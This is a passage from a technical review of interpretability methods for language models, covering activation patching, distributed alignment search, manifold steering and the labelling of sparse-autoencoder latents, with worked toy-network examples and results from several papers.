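which anyone following the usual recipe would add to turn a B into an A. The results are as follows.

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₁ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
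| B₂ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Average of A = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Both edits succeed. The edit to B₂ changes the answer through u₁, the unit that also recognises A₁, while the edit to B₁ changes it only through u₃. The vector δ subtracts 0.5 from x₄ because x₄ averages 0.5 across members of B, but B₁ starts with x₄ = 0, so the edit makes it −0.5. The weight of −1 turns this into +0.5, which activates u₃ for the first time. A researcher who looked only at the output would take both edits as confirmation that δ represents the difference between the classes as the network computes it.

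The network also does not classify the average of A as an A. The edit was built to convert the average of B, but it would fail to do so because δ moves that average exactly onto the average of A.

This weakens an argument that Grant and colleagues make about their own example. When they project B₁ + δ onto the nearest mixture of natural A inputs, the flip disappears, and they take this as confirmation that leaving the natural region caused the flip. But the mixtures of A₁ and A₂ form a line segment, and the point nearest to B₁ + δ is its midpoint, the average of A. All other points on the segment have positive scores. Projection also sends B₂ + δ to the midpoint and cancels that flip, even though it involved no silent unit. The activation of u₃ is therefore better evidence of a hidden pathway than the flip's disappearance under projection.

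### A change that appears only in another context

Grant and colleagues then extend the network to show how an edit can look safe in one context and fail in another. They add a number v₄, which comes from elsewhere in the input, and three outputs:

y_A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

y_B = 0.25

y_C = u₃ + v₄ − 1

The network predicts the class with the largest output, and A wins a tie with B. For B₁ + δ, where u₃ = 0.5, both y_A and y_B are 0.25 and y_C is v₄ − 0.5. If v₄ is below 0.75, the edited network predicts A, as the researcher intended.

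Now let v₄ be 1. Without an edit, u₃ is zero, so y_C is also zero and all four natural inputs keep their usual classes. The edited B₁ has y_C = 0.5 and is classified as C. No natural input is classified as C until v₄ exceeds 1.25. The edit lowers that threshold to 0.75, which a test with only small values of v₄ would not have revealed. B₂ + δ does not have this problem because it leaves u₃ at zero.

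Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which isn't feasible for a language model. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations, excluding movement that cannot affect the output, and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### Harmless and harmful departures

How far an edit moves a state is a poor predictor of the damage it does. In the network above, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any input leaves all three units unchanged, because the sum for u₁ changes by 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, the sum for u₂ by 0, and the sum for u₃ by 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. This vector is about seven times as long as δ and moves the state far from every natural input, but it doesn't affect any later computation. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly assumes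 that a model loses more of its abilities as its state moves further from the natural states. This may be roughly true along typical steering directions, but it can't hold for every direction.

Even an edit within the null-space is harmless only for some claims. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) doesn't change the layer's output, so it is harmless if the claim is only about that output. But it is misleading if the claim is about how much each input contributes to u₁, because x₁ now contributes 1.5 more and x₄ contributes 1.5 less. A researcher may also want to move a state within the null-space to test whether the network ignores that direction.

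The two successful flips can be judged in the same way. A claim only that adding δ to B₁ produces the answer A is correct. But the edit is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's term, to the claim that the network ordinarily recognises A by the same route, and it may fail in contexts where v₄ is larger. B₂ + δ better supports a claim about the natural route, but a third of the weighted input to u₁ comes from x₄, which is nonzero only in class B, so the edit has not turned B₂ into an ordinary A. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless departures can be valid for every claim.

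An edit can also mislead when every number stays within its natural range. In another of their examples, the output is

y = x₁ − x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₄

and x₁ always equals x₂ in natural data, so the two cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only x₂ from the latter into the former gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The sign has flipped as if x₂ carried the decision, although x₂ normally has no net effect. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, though it can arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few ways. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway, a case from patching experiments, likewise depends on a combination of directions that natural inputs do not produce.

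### Looking for hidden pathways in language models

Grant and colleagues offer an approximate test that projects the edited state onto its natural neighbours, adds the leftover part to other natural states, and classifies the departure as harmful if any output changes. In the toy network, this flags both B₁ + δ and B₂ + δ, so it doesn't distinguish the silent unit from the natural one. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for models that score answers during training, uses a cruder rule. It flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, then labels them harmless if the effect is small and pernicious if it is large. This rule makes every off-distribution patch that works suspect, and it labels a dormant change harmless until a context activates it.

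Measuring how well such tests work requires knowing which interventions really used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made it possible to find out by planting pathways in four open models (GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so they did not change the models' ordinary answers. Liu and Chen then intervened to change a verb from singular to plural or a pronoun from "he" to "she", and repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off. If the new answer disappeared, it had come through the wrong mechanism, a planted pathway.

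Liu and Chen scored each test by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance in every model. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen attribute this to the planted pathway, through which a small edit can change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Scores for Grant and colleagues' test varied widely, from 0.23 to 0.87.

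A test based on later layers did better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron's activity in natural runs with the same answer, held the neurons within those ranges during the intervention, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove neurons beyond their ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the cancellation example, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar natural patterns helped in some settings, but no version of the test was reliable for these pathways.

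The test also allows a limited estimate for unmodified models. For standard patching, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to depend on neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the direction it normally found and the main direction of variation at that layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes that remained on the verb task looked suspicious, though without a planted pathway they couldn't confirm the cause. The low rate for standard methods suggests that they rarely rely on pathways like u₃, but it is almost no evidence about unnatural combinations, because the same measure caught at most 2.6% of those that Liu and Chen had planted.

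### Keeping edits near natural activations

Because it is hard to tell which departures are harmful, Grant and colleagues try to reduce all of them. They add a term called the counterfactual latent loss to the training of DAS. For each patched state, they average natural activations that have the properties the patch should produce, and the term penalises differences in position or direction between the patched state and that average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

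A small network trained on artificial activations gave more precise results. The activations had two meaningful dimensions, which placed ten classes on a two-by-five grid, and sixteen dimensions of noise. With the standard training of DAS, the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032. Training with the new loss restricted to those dimensions reduced the distance to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99% with both methods.

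Grant and colleagues also tested whether the learned directions still worked on classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence in training went with higher accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). The slope was −0.34, so a reduction in divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 corresponds to a gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used different losses, so it is hard to credit the gain to divergence alone.

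The remedy doesn't target hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence only lowers the risk of activating one. Also, if the natural activations form separate groups, as A₁ and A₂ do, the average that the remedy targets may be a state that the network treats differently from either group.

Liu and Chen instead penalised DAS for unnatural activity in later layers, testing the penalty only on GPT-2. Without it, DAS learned to use the planted pathways, and 98.5 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on pathways that pushed neurons beyond their ranges. The penalty cut this share to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also stopped DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, 92 to 100% of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathways.

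Other groups have tried to steer along the shape of the natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which for weekdays forms a loop. Steering along the loop from one day to another passes through the days in between. A straight line between the two days crosses the loop's interior, where natural activations are rare. When they steered along that line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any day.

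Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs were from those the model gives without steering, added up along the path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curve reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8. Both methods' paths start and end at the same natural averages, so the comparison is about the states in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, and the paths they found bent along the fitted curve. This is evidence that the curve matters for the model's outputs on these tasks. The same may not be true elsewhere, since Qwen represents numbers along a curve but compares them using a single straight direction.

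The method requires a concept whose values have a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues measured only the next token, and they have not tested refusal or flattery, neither of which has a known curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to learn the shape from the activations, without labels. *Curveball Steering* (2026) suggests when following the curve is worth the extra work. On artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature, straight-line steering failed badly once the curvature exceeded about 8, and stronger steering widened the gap between it and curved steering.

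Luo and colleagues use a more general method that needs no curve for each concept. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. After steering an activation, they mix it half and half with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in about 20 steps. The result is closer to a natural activation but keeps much of the intended change.

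They tried this on 500 randomly chosen SAE latents. Another language model scored how well the steered text matched each latent's description and how fluent it was. At the same fluency, text produced with the cleaned-up activations expressed the description more strongly. They found similar improvements for vectors that give a model a character trait, and for positive sentiment. Some failures of SAE steering may therefore come from the state the edit creates rather than from a wrong description. However, the scores do not show which later units produced the better text, and Liu and Chen's tests could not identify the right mechanism from how close activations at the edited layer were to natural ones.

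*MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts, rests on the related hypothesis that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay near natural activations preserve other concepts better. The noise added by Luo and colleagues' correction destroys some information. Passing unedited activations through the correction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstruction. The diffusion model used for this correction has 3.4 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model it corrects. It also covers only one layer and treats each token separately, so it cannot detect a combination of activations that is unnatural only across several tokens.

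## Patching experiments: a learned direction that outdoes the whole state

Grant and colleagues built their silent unit by hand, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already found a similar case in a language model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they used DAS to find a single direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Patching that direction changed the model's answer far more than patching the entire layer did. The layer contains the direction, so it is unclear where the additional effect comes from.

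### A direction in a layer that seems to do nothing

The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. An earlier circuit analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

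Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch makes the model give the repeated name. They used the difference between the two names' logits to measure what percentage of the model's preference for the right name the patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched at the last token | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
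|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

They explain the MLP result with a toy network that has three hidden units. It turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The unit h₂ is connected but dormant, because it is always zero.

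Now let x be 1, and patch from a run in which x is 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), and the part of it along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if x had become 5, although h₃ is still 1. The variation in h₁ determines how far the patch moves the state, and the movement of h₂ changes the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would do nothing.

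Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden activations, which pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space are therefore disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later in the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the direction lost most of its effect.

They expect to find such a direction in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found a more effective one after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which are unlikely to contain any learned information about the order of names. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed which city the model gave for a landmark, while patching the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect. Each such patch corresponds to a rank-one weight edit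 that changes the layer's output in the same way at that token. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that causal tracing had not identified.

However, they do not reject DAS. The direction it found in the residual stream kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

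### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is geometric. The directions along which inputs make activations vary need not be at right angles to the disconnected directions, which later computations ignore. A direction that faithfully follows what the network computes will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and losing some of its effect when that part is removed does not show that the direction is faulty.

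They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network, the unit that both sides agree carries x. The weights from the hidden units to the output are (0, 2, 1), so the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction keeps only a fifth of its effect.

This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction preserves two fifths of the effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Makelov and colleagues' code instead rescales the remainder to length one, so both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their counterexample. That is wrong for this network, but their broader point holds, because the test can't distinguish the faithful direction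 from the illusory one with or without rescaling.

They also argue that a network can implement the same function in more than one way, just as x − x + x copies x twice. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. But they argue that a comparable rotation in a real model would have to mix components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs.

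Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 92% right, which they count as a failure to find anything. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit measure would show half of the preference gone, but the answer would be the same. In their own replication, DAS flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so anyone who judged by accuracy would already have dismissed the MLP. They object most strongly to the experiment on facts, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may have learned only to produce one answer.

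Makelov and colleagues tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates, so that last objection does not apply to them. They argue that half of the preference is a lot for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer. They think it is unlikely that the layer holds two real signals that normally cancel, one of which the patch isolates, because the same would have to be true of almost every MLP layer on the path. The experiment with random weights seems to be the best evidence for their view. Wu and colleagues, however, would take the effect as a sign of latent causal structure if it were well established. That part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, but experiments can measure how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site.

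### How a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a site from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed at that site. They measure the effects of this patch and of every learned direction as the change in the log odds of the source's answer against the base's answer.

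Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the gradient of the output. To first order, adding a vector v changes the output by w·v. So if Δ is the sum of several perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5). The part of Δ along (1, 1)/√2 is (0.5, 0.5), and the rest is (0.5, −0.5). Their effects are:

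- whole: 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 1
- part: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3
- rest: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2

Patching the part has three times the effect of patching the whole because the rest lowers the output by 2. Both runs have the same second coordinate, so the input contains no opposing feature. Patching the part alone raises that coordinate by 0.5 and leaves out the rest, which would lower it again. The runs actually differ along (1, 0), and patching that direction gives an effect of exactly 1, so the learned direction scores higher even though it represents the difference less accurately.

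With w = (0, 5), the effect is 0 for the whole state, 2.5 for the part and −2.5 for the rest. The first coordinate is now disconnected and the second is dormant, as in Makelov and colleagues' account. So the same geometry can produce an effect when patching the whole state has none, or inflate an effect that already exists.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also derive how large the inflation can be. If all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change of the state, the largest effect of a single direction is

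½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large as the whole state's.

The training objective determines how much of this range a method uses. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. Until that probability is close to 1, the loss favours larger effects, even ones larger than the whole state produces. A squared-error loss with a chosen effect as its target penalises overshooting.

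### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks that included grammar, sentiment and facts about cities. They began with the final state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect.

DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. DAS trained from the same starting directions, but with a squared error aimed at each pair's total effect, ended up a median of 3% away from that target.

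They checked whether the whole state scored low because the inputs also differed in a second, opposing feature. In one set of grammar tasks, the subject changed from one noun to another as well as from singular to plural. When they changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. It also did so on most held-out prompts, but often not when the test sentences were constructed differently from the training sentences.

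Earlier in the network, a site usually carries only part of the information, so we compare the learned direction's effect with that of patching the whole state at the same site. In six small models, directions learned by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but the whole state had no clear effect, even when it was patched together with another part of the sentence. The direction's effects at these sites were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

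In one example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters receives a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The other input expresses the opposite sentiment. Effects are given as multiples of the total effect, and the whole-state column allows for patching a second region of the same layer.

| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
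|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

A map of learned effects would suggest that layer 10 still carries most of the sentiment at "cherished", but patching the whole state shows that little of it reaches the output from that word. The last column shows the effect that remains when the attention weights are frozen at their values from the unpatched run. Almost all the excess at "cherished" depends on later heads attending more to the patched word. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but only about 10% of the whole state's effect.

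Inside the network, changing the objective helps only if the new objective has the right target. Training the direction with a squared error toward the total effect made its effect exceed that of the whole state by nearly as much as cross-entropy did, because most sites produce only a fraction of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used each site's whole-state effect as the target, the learned effect came close to it, as expected, since they trained the direction to match it. If the objective can set the size of an effect, that size is not independent evidence of what the network does.

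The excess doesn't require training either. On tasks where the calculation was possible, the untrained difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole state, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects come from actual runs of the model.

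### Two published results

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction trained with DAS scored 109.8% in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They patched the direction at every position of one layer. Patching the whole state at those positions recreates the other run, so it scores exactly 100%. No part of the layer can carry more information about the input than the whole layer, so the extra 9.8 points can't be evidence of a better representation.

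They may also be noise. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and obtained 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0 to 137.4%. Across seven models, the interval contained 100% in six and lay below it in one. Tigges and colleagues also trained the direction only at the adjective, so the training objective did not directly reward the effect across the whole layer. The example shows why a score needs a reference, but it is weak evidence that cross-entropy inflates effects.

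CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2024, provides stronger evidence. It uses 29 tasks to rank methods for locating grammatical features. DAS ranked first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the two inputs, an error that affected 19 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods combined did so in 76 of 600 comparisons. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error and retrained DAS, it still had the highest score on all 19 affected tasks at the five model sizes they tested.

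DAS's lead over whole-state patching consisted almost entirely of effects that the whole state did not produce. DAS had not found better sites, because patching the whole state had about as much effect at DAS's best sites as at the best sites for whole-state patching. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On this measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method locates features best. Some of the benchmark's maps have better support. Arora and colleagues had traced a path through one model for words such as "ever", which need an earlier word such as "no", and the same path appeared with whole-state patching.

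Accuracy scores, which Wu and colleagues prefer, still need a reference. DAS had significantly higher accuracy than the whole state at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where its effect was larger, which could look like better localisation. At another 322 of these sites, both had perfect accuracy, so the score hid DAS's larger effect.

### Maps that can fit almost any hypothesis

The theory behind DAS, causal abstraction, treats a network as implementing an algorithm if corresponding interventions on both have the same results. The theory also allows invertible maps other than the rotation DAS uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily flexible, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every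 layer has some activation leading to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps.

A flexible enough map can produce this result if every input produces a distinct activation. The map can identify both inputs and select a patched state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

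Sutter and colleagues tried this on the task with two names, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised networks, which can't do the task. But their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed these maps, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it always would. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy during training more closely, but sometimes exceeded it.

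*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, so restricting the maps to linear ones looks reasonable for language models. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can join directions that the network uses separately. Suppose one direction separates inputs into groups by some property and another steers the output. If the groups are far enough apart, some invertible linear map makes the first direction appear to control the second.

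They demonstrated this using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained one such map in a Pythia model to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, as if "The woman" required "are". English has no such rule, but the intervention had a strong effect.

The same kind of map appeared to locate a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B: whether a 1 is carried in two-digit addition. If 27 + 64 gives 91, patching in "no carry" should give 81, and it often did. But removing the two dimensions the map found lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions. Unlike the dormant direction in GPT-2, the steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs, so the edited state wouldn't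 necessarily look unnatural.

### What a patching result has to report

Researchers need to report the effect of the whole state at the same site, in the same units and with an interval, before the effect of a learned direction can count as evidence about the unmodified network. If the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend attributing the excess to the direction that the objective selected. If the whole state has no clear effect, they advise against taking the learned direction's effect as evidence that the network uses the site. Their full check, which includes freezing attention, needs at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs and no gradients.

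This reference works when the desired answer is the one the source input would produce. It would expose the gender map, because the model gives a singular verb for both "The man" and "The woman", so swapping their whole states should not make the verb plural. It doesn't help with the carried 1 in addition, because patching the whole state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 would tend to bring over the answer 29, whereas the hypothesis predicts 81, the sum without the carry. In such cases researchers need other evidence, such as whether removing the subspace impairs the ordinary computation.

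Researchers also need to state the training objective and the kind of map, since either can produce the reported effect. Testing on new names and sentence constructions can reveal whether the map has memorised its training examples. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised network shows how much the method can achieve when the network has learned nothing.

Whole-state patching also has limits. It measures a net effect, so two signals that cancel can produce a value near zero. It also combines states from two runs unless it covers a whole layer or the final state. In one Pythia model, patching the whole state at only the adjective and the verb produced about 120% of the total effect, without any training.

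The comparison also doesn't establish that a direction is described correctly. The illusory direction in the toy network has the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. They argue that it is faithful because earlier heads that signal the order of the names write to it, and later heads that copy a name read from a similar direction.

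## Steering experiments: does a description predict the effect?

Correlations in ordinary text do not determine what an edit will do, so the direct way to test a direction's label is to steer with the direction and check whether the model behaves as the label predicts. Most such experiments use SAE latents.

### Labelling a latent from both ends

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on thousands of latents in older open models. They steered with each latent, and with two random latents, on open-ended prompts such as "I think". They set the strengths so that all three changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Another language model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the original latent's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

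For latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, labels based on activating texts led to the right set 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels based on the tokens a latent promotes through the unembedding matrix. Labels based on activating texts were better for predicting which sentences activate the latent. Labels that used both kinds of evidence did best on both tests, by a further 6 to 10%.

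One latent is active on sentences about business competition, and steering with it promotes the word "war". Both observations are correct, and together they suggest that the latent promotes "war" in business contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which a latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes words about reputation but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

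Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, estimated how often the text that activates a latent differs in meaning from the tokens the latent makes more likely. They gave an AI agent tools to find activating text and to amplify a latent and see which tokens became more likely. The agent revised its description of each latent to predict both well, and succeeded for 215 of 250 latents in Gemma-2-2B.

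- In 29% of the 215, both descriptions expressed the same concept. One latent is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- In 64%, the concepts were different but related. A latent that is active on tourism promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", and one that is active on "alone" promotes "horrible" and "cruel".
- In 7%, there was no evident connection. One latent is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

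The 64% depends on how strictly one interprets "the same concept". Liu and colleagues include a latent that is active on legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes". Steering with it would have roughly the effect its public label, "Legislative codes and statutes", suggests, but steering with the "alone" latent would not have the effect suggested by its label, "Isolation and individualism".

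### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replaced written descriptions with two scores that a program can compute. Both start from ℓ, the list of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most through the unembedding matrix. If T is the set of tokens on which the latent is most active in a large collection of text, the input score is the share of T that also appears in ℓ:

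S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they steer strongly with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token in ℓ that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the score is roughly the rise in that token's probability.

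In a random sample of 6,800 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, only a few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Latents in the layers between tended to have low values on both.

A latent in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82, because it is active on tokens such as "primary", which its direction also promotes, but its output score is only 0.000005. At low and medium strength, steering on "She saw a" produced ordinary sentences with no evident link to "primary". At high strength, the model kept repeating "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it worked over a range of strengths, producing, for example, text about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her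 hair was hers". When the strength was too high, the output again became repetitive.

The "primary" latent arguably has the right description, but a latent that marks a word as present need not make the model produce that word. As Arad and colleagues note, the model continued as though the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a likely next word. Some of the few latents with high values on both scores behave similarly. Steering with one whose top token is "contact" produced "lenses", and steering with one for "mission" produced "statement".

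The texts that activate a latent can also have something in common even if its input score is low. A latent that activates on words that usually precede "hair" would score zero, because "hair" is the next token, not the current one.

Choosing latents by output score improves steering, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from ℓ appeared in the steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Some of this gain is expected because the output score uses the same list of tokens. They therefore also used AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another model judges, on a scale from 0 to 2, whether the text expresses a concept from the latent's written label.

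| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench's creators reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the first row. Compared with their own repeat of the experiment, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The last row averages only over concepts whose latents passed the threshold, so it shows that the selection score can identify latents worth using, but not that an SAE has a good latent for every concept. Liu and colleagues later tried the same selection method on Gemma-2-2B, and their figures imply that it did about 6% worse than no selection. Choosing latents by their agent's descriptions of both ends did 23% better than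 no selection.

### Two features for "green"

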